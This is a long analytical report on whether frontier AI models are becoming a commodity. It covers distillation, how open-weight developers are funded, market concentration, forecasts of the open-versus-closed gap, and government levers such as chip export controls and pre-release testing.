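Distillation saves more, because training on a stronger model's answers is cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models that Alibaba had published. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97.3%, and the smallest distilled model, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 83.9%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and the smallest model 33.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, nearly as many as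 R1 uses at once, scored 62.1% on the science questions.

Distillation takes little text by the industry's standards. Around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at $15 per million tokens. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot of extracting. Denain and Wu suggest that such copying could explain why MiniMax spent relatively little on experiments, but Z.ai spent almost as large a share on them as OpenAI did, so the pattern is weak.

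Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing several times smaller but does not remove it. Distilled models can do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A leading firm can also keep its best model to itself. Models learn long tasks partly by trial and error, and a follower has to pay for that training itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open-weight models, calls distillation "not a panacea" in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Given the difference in computing, he is surprised that the closed models' lead has not grown.

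Copying takes time as well as money. Ho assumes that a new training run lasts about three months, even for a company that knows exactly what to do. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released the closed model it matched. Unless a short extra run on the previous Kimi was enough, Moonshot must have started training before Anthropic's release. The best followers probably do much of their own research at the same time as the leaders, with some help from copying.

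### Who pays for open-weight models?

For now, investors pay most of the cost of training. Moonshot's revenue was running at more than $300 million a year by mid-June 2026, three times the early-March level, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). The company raised over $2 billion in May. In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion more and raised $3.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in its headline in Singapore dollars. The two rounds together came to about 18 times Moonshot's annualized revenue.

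Moonshot then filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion, and considered listing in Shanghai too. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this partly to its need for cash and partly to a queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. According to LatePost, Moonshot needs cash because a better model brings in more requests, each request uses computing power, and the next model has to be trained at the same time.

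Dina (2026) observes in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that investors have kept paying more even though open-weight AI loses money. Their optimism has some basis, because revenue is growing quickly from a low level. Z.ai took in 954 million yuan (about $140 million) in the first half of 2026 and reported annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in August. MiniMax took in $117 million and reported annualised revenue of more than $800 million. LatePost warns that neither company has explained how it annualises its revenue. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

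Some of the backers have other reasons to pay. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone company China Mobile among Moonshot's investors. Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud computing, which good free models make more useful. Meituan has also trained its own 1.6-trillion-parameter model and says it used only Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon, which published the weights of Ergo in December, earns money when customers rent its computers to run any model.

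Moonshot has also been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of the revenue if they host Kimi. This could solve the problem that MongoDB and Elastic had when cloud companies rented out their free databases. It would also make open-weight models somewhat less free, since the cloud companies would presumably pass on the fee.

The Chinese state has an industrial interest in cheap models. *Two Loops*, published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in March 2026, argued that open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, and that their use of it strengthens Chinese manufacturing. The commission advises the US Congress and tends to emphasise Chinese strengths. If its argument is right, though, funding for these models could continue after private investors lose patience.

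Companies with other businesses can also change their minds about releasing open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and to "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba, long one of the main publishers of open weights, launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

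Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble before the closed developers, perhaps as early as late 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. Moonshot's fundraising doesn't fit that forecast so far, but any effect on the models would not show until 2027. If funding did tighten, the models already published would stay available, and closed developers would have more time to earn back the cost of each new model.

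### How concentrated is each layer?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. Ten suppliers with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000, four with 25% each give 2,500, and a single supplier gives the maximum, 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

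Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer that AI depends on. For minerals, the suppliers are countries.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit | 8,100 | 1.2 |
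| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Lithography, the printing of the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Model use is spread across about a dozen providers, while a single firm does almost 90% of advanced chip packaging. Despite the high cost of training, the use of models is therefore much less concentrated than the supply of the equipment developers buy.

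Akimitsu adds that mineral supply is concentrated at the refining stage, while reserves are more widely spread. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants. He thinks the danger in these layers is losing the supply, because a higher price for a small input hardly changes the cost of the final product. Price matters more for memory, which Epoch AI estimates makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

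The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. Cloud computing scores 1,410 in Akimitsu's table, but basic cloud services in Britain score at least 1,825, which counts as highly concentrated. That figure uses the UK competition regulator's lowest estimates of market share, which are 30% each for Amazon and Microsoft and 5% for Google (30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825).

An index based on spending would probably also look quite different from one based on use. On OpenRouter, the leading American developers' closed models handled 23% of the tokens in July but probably took most of the money. The index also leaves out ownership ties, such as Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, with which they compete. Several economists whom Akimitsu cites have warned that a high score can mean that the best firm won its customers fairly, and that a low score does not guarantee low prices.

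### Could AI-driven research let a leader pull away?

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a developer with better models than its competitors uses them to do research faster, which produces still better models. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader moves further ahead each time and eventually dominates the market. Secrecy would be only part of the reason for its lead, because followers would be copying an older model with weaker tools. Distillation might not help them catch up, because developers can use a model in their own research without releasing it.

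The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey and overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

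Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI was not yet building itself, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

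Both accounts can be accurate because they concern different companies and different measures. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI to practise on and to check.

Sceptics reply that code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, discusses this limit in an essay about Anthropic. If coding takes half of a team's time and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding only doubles the team's speed. A commenter on the essay said that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Experiments are another bottleneck. They use most of a developer's research computing, and an AI that thinks of ten times as many still needs chips to run them. This slows every company, especially those with few chips.

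The other reply is that discoveries spread no matter how the leader made them. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Released models show no break in that cycle yet. The leading closed developers are nearly level, and open-weight models still follow them within months.

The difference in ability can grow even when the time lag stays constant. If the whole field starts to improve twice as fast and open-weight models stay four months behind, they will trail by as much progress as the field used to make in eight months.

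## How can commoditization be forecast, and how have past forecasts done?

A forecast that AI models "will become a commodity" can be checked only once someone names a figure that would show this and a date for looking it up. Five published figures can be used, but at the end of 2026 they support different conclusions. Open-weight models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, for example, while closed models take most of the money. Past forecasters erred in both directions, mostly by extending a recent trend too far.

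### Five figures to watch

| Figure | Question for 31 December 2027 | Baseline | If models become a commodity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | How many days earlier had a closed model reached the score of the best open-weight model? | 93 days, 3 December 2026 | Falls |
| Price premium | How many times the price of the best open-weight model does the best closed model cost? | 3.3 times, July 2026 | Falls towards 1 |
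| Share of use | What share of OpenRouter's tokens and spending goes to open-weight models? | 78% of tokens, just over a quarter of spending, November 2026 | Spending share rises |
| Gross margin | What gross margin does Anthropic report for the year? | About 85%, first half of 2026 | Falls |
| Firms at the frontier | How many developers have a model within three points of the top score on Epoch AI's general index? | 3, October 2026 | Rises |

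Small changes in the wording of a forecasting question can change the answer a great deal. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website to forecast the open-weight lag in 2027. *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, a copy of his question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gives a steady past delay of 24 months, with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 405B as the latest example. OpenAI released GPT-4 only 16 months before Meta published that model, so 24 months is about right only if one counts from the end of GPT-4's training. Carlini's own rule for settling the question counts from the first closed model that scored as well as the open-weight one, and Raschka got 71 days by counting that way.

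The price premium depends on which models one compares. The 3.3 in the table is for Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3. Using July prices, Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), closed models handled 22% to 27% of tokens in November and took nearly three-quarters of spending, so customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much on average for a closed token as for an open-weight one. The ratio was about eight in 2025, so it has not shrunk, even though OpenRouter's average price per token fell 84% between January and November.

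Share of use is the easiest figure to find and probably the most misleading. Open-weight models went from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens to 78% in a year. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports 56% in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. But Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, told customers in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone, compared with OpenRouter's total of about 36 trillion. Neither figure includes direct use of ChatGPT or Claude.

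A margin forecast has to specify the accounting measure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 at 11%, but the company's operating loss of $567 million that quarter works out to a margin of about −3%. Adjusted figures leave out costs such as employees' share awards. Tully instead takes revenue per dollar of computing, including computing used for research, from Anthropic's filing. It rose from under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

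Counting firms at the frontier is difficult because a company can lead one leaderboard and trail on another. The prediction market Polymarket asks every month which company has the best model, and settles the bets using Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Google or Anthropic won all 15 monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). OpenAI won none, although it shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Ranks also exaggerate differences. In mid-2026 the open-weight GLM-5.1 was about 27th on Arena, but its score implies that users would have preferred its answer to the leader's about 45% of the time.

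### Starting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school textbook in Israel. After a year, the members estimated that they needed about two more. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and the expert realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight more years. Reference-class forecasting means looking first at how often similar cases, called the reference class, ended a given way, and only then at the details of one's own case.

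For AI, the difficulty is deciding which cases are similar.

| Reference class | Why AI might belong | What happened | Forecast for AI developers | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Switching is easy and good free versions exist | The price fell to zero and one company got about two-thirds of use | Firms with other income give models away, and defaults decide who leads | Every AI answer costs money to produce |
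| Cloud computing | Sellers run large data centres and charge by use | Three firms hold 61% of spending, and two of them report margins above a third | A few developers stay profitable | Customers have so far found it easier to change models than clouds |
| Airlines | Equipment is expensive and customers compare similar services | Net margins of 2% to 4% | Customers gain and developers earn little | An airline doesn't have to design a better plane every year |
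| Leading-edge chips | Each generation costs more than the last | About two dozen manufacturers in the early 2000s became three, and TSMC leads | One or two developers survive | Nobody can download a chip factory |

Four of Narayanan and Kapur's six industries became commodities, a base rate of 67%. The rate is 50% for the four cases in the table, if browsers and airlines count as commodities. It falls to 0% if only the cloud is treated as comparable to AI, and rises to 100% if only airlines are.

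A reference class with one case can only repeat that case's outcome, so the wider classes are better starting points. Even six cases are very few, and forecasters should then adjust the estimate for how AI differs from the average case. The cloud differs most clearly from the airlines in how hard it is for customers to leave.

Browsers are a special case because Google could afford to give Chrome away. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* quotes the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Chrome and Android were "moats" protecting Google's search profits. Gurley thought the strategy worked because software has no cost per use. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says AI is still nothing like this. He thinks only Nvidia has a strong reason to give models away, because it sells more chips if more people run them. If he is right, browsers are a weaker precedent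 for AI than their familiarity suggests.

### "We have no moat"

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo, according to Fortune (2023). He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage over competitors, and that open-source AI would beat them both. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it.

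| Sernau's claim | What has happened since | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People won't pay for a restricted model if a free one is about as good | Closed models take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter | Wrong so far |
| Small models that many people improve cheaply will overtake giant ones | Amazon's open-weight Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, some 85 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models he praised | Wrong |
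| Developers can't keep their methods secret for long | Open-weight models usually match closed ones within months | Mostly right |
| Meta is the clear winner from open models | Chinese developers publish the best ones, and Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed | Wrong |
| Open models will eventually eclipse OpenAI | Closed models still lead, but he gave no date | Can't be scored |

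Sernau's evidence was real but easy to misread. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small model called Koala for about $100, and in more than half of comparisons users preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference. Weeks later, largely the same researchers found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Sernau had also seen only about a month of very fast progress, after Meta's first Llama model leaked that March. Much of that progress was catching up on things that were easy to copy.

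The first claim is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always reply that the free models were not yet good enough. It would be testable if someone specified how small the gap in quality had to be. At the time of the price comparison in the table of indicators, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 were two points apart on a general index, and Fable 5 cost 3.3 times as much. That is reasonable evidence that customers will pay for something general tests don't measure.

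### Amodei's training costs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast training costs several times. In August 2023 he said "we may have a $10 billion model" by 2025 (Fortune, 2024). In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion (The Decoder). According to Grogan, the same projection put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Amodei later said he expected $10 billion and $100 billion models in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to ITPro.

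The April 2024 forecast for a single training run was about ten times too high even at its low end. The most expensive run that Epoch AI had identified by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A more cautious forecast from the same period has been much more accurate so far. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year since 2016 and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. At 2.4-fold growth a year, Amodei's own April 2024 figure of $100 million would reach about $580 million two years later, which is consistent with the most expensive run Epoch AI identified.

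Amodei was much closer if the cost of a model includes the research behind it, since Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Developers also publish few figures, so a more expensive run could still come to light. Amodei was forecasting what the leaders would spend, which can be very high even when a follower needs little. Grogan therefore goes too far in treating DeepSeek R1's reported training cost of under $6 million as a refutation of the whole projection. That figure also covers only the final run of R1's base model.

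### A line that reached zero on 3 December

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written about six months before that date, examined a chart circulating on Twitter. The lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not trust the line, so he repeated the calculation on 18 tests and indexes from Artificial Analysis. He found that the average lag had stayed almost constant, at just under five months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

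On 3 December the measured lag was 93 days, so the trend line was three months too low and the flat average was nearly two months too high. The comparison is rough because Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index from the one behind the trend line, but no open-weight model matched the best closed one on any index.

Anyone could also have seen in advance that the line was flawed, because it predicted that open-weight models would pull ahead after 3 December and extend their lead every month. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others catch up, which explains why lines like this fail. A line fitted to the catching-up part of one cycle will always predict that the lag is about to vanish.

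### Mistakes in the other direction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite mistake to Sernau's. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he expected open models to fade as American developers kept their methods secret. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions and marks only this one wrong, because open-weight models were three to six months behind. A reader objected that open-weight models are far behind the frontier and that investors clearly think closed ones have a lasting advantage. The grader stood by the verdict but conceded that the margin was not huge. The scorecard would reopen the question only if the lag exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

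Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a typical question, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He thought readers were especially pessimistic about how cheap models would become. On training costs, people who expected runs of tens of billions of dollars gave wide ranges, while those who expected none above $1 billion were very confident. The confident group has been right so far about single runs, but growth of 2.4-fold a year would take the record cost past $1 billion before the end of 2027.

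### Forecasts that are still open

FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will top a major general leaderboard for at least 91 days in 2027, a quarter of the year. A day on which two models tie counts as half a day. FutureSearch puts the chance that an open-weight model reaches first place at all at 35% to 45%. If one does, the implied chance that it holds first place for enough days is about one in three (0.13 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.33). A typical lead has lasted only about seven weeks, so an open-weight model would probably have to take first place twice.

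This forecast is about open-weight models taking the lead, which is much harder to achieve than commoditization. They could remain second best indefinitely and still force prices down, as long as most customers were satisfied with them.

Lambert expects closed developers to pull clearly ahead. In *What comes next with open models* he put open-weight models 6 to 18 months behind, longer than most measured gaps, and thought the gap was more likely to grow than shrink. His reason, from his Interconnects list of mid-2026 bets, is that closed developers can train on the real work people do in products such as Claude Code, and their competitors have no equivalent source. He also expects American open-weight models to slowly regain users from Chinese ones starting in early 2027, and open-weight models overall to take a growing share of repetitive work done through APIs.

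The two forecasts about adoption would be easy to settle from OpenRouter's yearly figures. The forecast that closed models will pull ahead is harder to settle, because Lambert thinks their advantages don't show up well on tests. If open models' lag on public tests stays at four months through 2027, he could say that the tests missed the difference, and nobody could prove him wrong. Private tests would be a fairer measure. *How far behind are open models*, the analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag on private tests at eight to ten months, so if it grows to more than a year by the end of 2027, that would be good evidence for him.

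Small prediction markets are nearly useless for forecasting commoditization. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* put the chance of a yes in 2030 at 75%. The wording implies that open-weight models were already a year behind, but a commenter pointed out that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. Only 16 people had traded, using play money, and the price may mostly reflect guesses about how the question's creator will settle it.

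Larger markets have the opposite problem. They settle clearly, but their questions are narrow. Polymarket will check Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026 and pay out on the company in first place. Kalshi, a competing exchange, will check the same leaderboard two hours earlier and pay out on a named model. In October, Google won on Polymarket, while every model listed on Kalshi lost. Neither market covers how far ahead the winner is or what its lead is worth.

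Expert surveys could fill part of this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicts the scores of both open and closed models for 2025, 2027 and 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The difference between the two predictions is the gap the panel expects, in points. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that past forecasts underestimated AI progress, both those by experts and those by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. If both kinds of model improve faster than expected, the predicted gap could still be right.

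### A small probability tree

FutureSearch's two steps form a simple probability tree, in which the forecaster estimates the chance of each step and multiplies those chances along the path. The tree below applies this method to a different question, whether selling access to models will be a thin-margin business at the end of 2029, with gross margins below 50% at the leading developers. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

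Suppose there is a 75% chance that open-weight models stay within six months of closed ones. If they do, suppose there is a 40% chance that most business customers find it easy to switch. If switching is easy, suppose there is a 60% chance that computing is plentiful enough for sellers to take each other's customers. If open-weight models fall further behind, suppose there is still a 10% chance of a price war among the closed developers.

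| Path | Calculation | Chance | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lag, easy switching, plentiful computing | 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.60 | 18% | Thin |
| Short lag, easy switching, scarce computing | 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.40 | 12% | Wide while the shortage lasts |
| Short lag, hard switching | 0.75 × 0.60 | 45% | Wide |
| Long lag, price war among closed developers | 0.25 × 0.10 | 2.5% | Thin |
| Long lag, no price war | 0.25 × 0.90 | 22.5% | Wide |

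Multiplying the steps gives a 20.5% probability of thin margins, well below the 67% base rate from Narayanan and Kapur's industries. The gap is a reason to be cautious about the method, because multiplying several steps tends to produce a low number, particularly if the forecaster has left out other routes to the same result, such as Microsoft or Google giving models away with office software.

The tree is more useful for finding out which estimate matters most. The next table shows the result of changing each number while holding the others fixed.

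| Estimate changed | Range tried | Chance of thin margins |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag stays under six months | 50% to 90% | 17% to 23% |
| Customers find it easy to switch | 20% to 70% | 11.5% to 34% |
| Computing becomes plentiful | 40% to 80% | 14.5% to 26.5% |

Switching matters most, partly because its range is the widest. That range is reasonable because the evidence conflicts. Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider in a year, while OpenRouter's customers moved most of their tokens to open-weight models within months. The lag, which people argue about most, matters least. It has stayed under a year since 2024, and even a very short lag has little effect on margins if customers don't switch.

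A forecaster of margins should therefore track spending. If open-weight models' share of OpenRouter spending rose from a quarter to a half, the forecaster should sharply raise the estimate for switching. Another rise in the models' share of tokens would be much weaker evidence.

For governments the first branch matters most, because it alone determines whether anyone can download a model only a few months behind the best. In this tree the chance that such a model is available is 75%, and in three-quarters of those cases the leading developers still earn wide margins.

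## Where can oversight take hold today?

Governments' strongest control is over the few companies that run closed frontier models. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two strongest models, a US government order led the company to withdraw them from every customer. No government could withdraw a published open-weight model in this way. The United States tests closed models before release if their developers agree, and it has decided for now not to extend that testing to open-weight models or to ban Chinese ones. The European Union and California have binding rules for developers. Both use the amount of training compute to decide which models need the most attention, but that amount is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

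### Why computing power looked governable

In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues compared the main inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and argued that governments could control computing power most easily. Akimitsu repeats their four reasons. Computing power is detectable, because a frontier training run needs large buildings, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, which nobody can do with a published file. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also extremely concentrated, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

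Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can do little about the tightest bottlenecks in this supply chain because those bottlenecks are under foreign or state control. Governments use export controls instead. He cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who wrote in 2019 that a state hosting the centre of a network can cut others off and monitor what passes through. Export licensing gives the United States some of both powers, since a seller has to name the buyer before shipping.

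### Chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip's score under the rule is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, above the limit of 4,800 set in October 2023 for data-centre chips.

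Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay under the limit. The government restricted it anyway in April 2025 and relented in July. Axios (2025) quoted a think-tank official who said that blocking a chip designed to comply had sent the wrong signal. Opponents of H20 sales answered that the chip was still among the best for inference. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores as high as the H100 and has more memory. The Commerce Department then began considering licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, instead of presuming refusal.

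In the 1990s the US government raised its export limits on computers because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. This time it chose to allow sales of the H200 chip to China, hoping to take business from Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. Within days David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

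Nvidia has to obey American law, but the US government can't see what a licensed buyer computes or switch off a chip that is already in China. Smugglers also get some chips past export controls. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (Select Committee on China, 2026) describes both legal and illegal purchases.

### What has weakened the case

Chip controls can delay a developer trying to be first to a new level of ability. They do much less to stop others from catching up, because matching an existing model takes far less computing than being first to reach its level. The News reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that open models let China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

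Sastry and colleagues' argument is also strongest for training, but an attacker needs only the finished weights and enough chips to run them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) therefore wants governments to judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

Chip shortages still hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a Chinese developer serves, but not how many download its models. Their effect on training may fade, since Meituan says it trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips.

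### Cloud customers

Cloud companies could tell a government who is renting thousands of AI chips, but American law has not made them report it. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. The department had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

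Export rules had a similar gap. They covered shipping a chip to China but generally did not cover renting the same chip to a Chinese customer over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department control such remote access.

Without a reporting rule, the government learns of a suspicious training run only if the provider volunteers the information or investigators ask. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell closed models such as Anthropic's, so when a government makes a developer restrict one of these models, the restriction also reaches customers who use it through those companies' clouds.

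### Testing before release

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Part of the reason for the shift was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had called it too dangerous for public release.

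Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get the model.

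By its own terms, this part of the order also does not authorise compulsory licences. The order's tests cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who uses it. A mixed group of officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.

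Officials asked to test models as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more realistic, but a fault found that late is expensive to fix, and the developer has a strong reason to argue that it is minor.

The secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models has drawn criticism from both left and right. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition wanted the text published and noted that the companies that had read it were large. The White House still had not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

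### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The framework exempts open-weight models and adds that nothing in it restricts them once released. One argument for the exemption, reported by Fortune (2026), is that it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. In an open letter in July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others had argued more broadly that restrictions on open-weight models could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed, though The Decoder pointed out that most of the companies behind the letter had business interests in open models.

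Critics reply that the government has exempted the models it worries about most. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese developers.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the framework is voluntary and Moonshot would probably not submit a model even if it could. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

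Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model, open or closed, for risks involving hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. Such a rule would cover hosting companies and businesses in the United States, but not a person who downloads a model from a foreign site.

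For now, the exemption probably does little to weaken oversight of American models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed Claude Fable 5 by about six months, so the reviewers might not have counted it as state of the art. The exemption would matter more if an American company released a frontier open-weight model. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

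Governments can also test open-weight models after release without anyone's permission, as the American and British testing institutes did with GLM-5.2. They can use the results to warn defenders, but by then attackers have the model too.

### Binding rules in Europe and California

The EU and California chose to put legal duties on developers.

| | US federal framework | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
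|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Binding since January 2026 |
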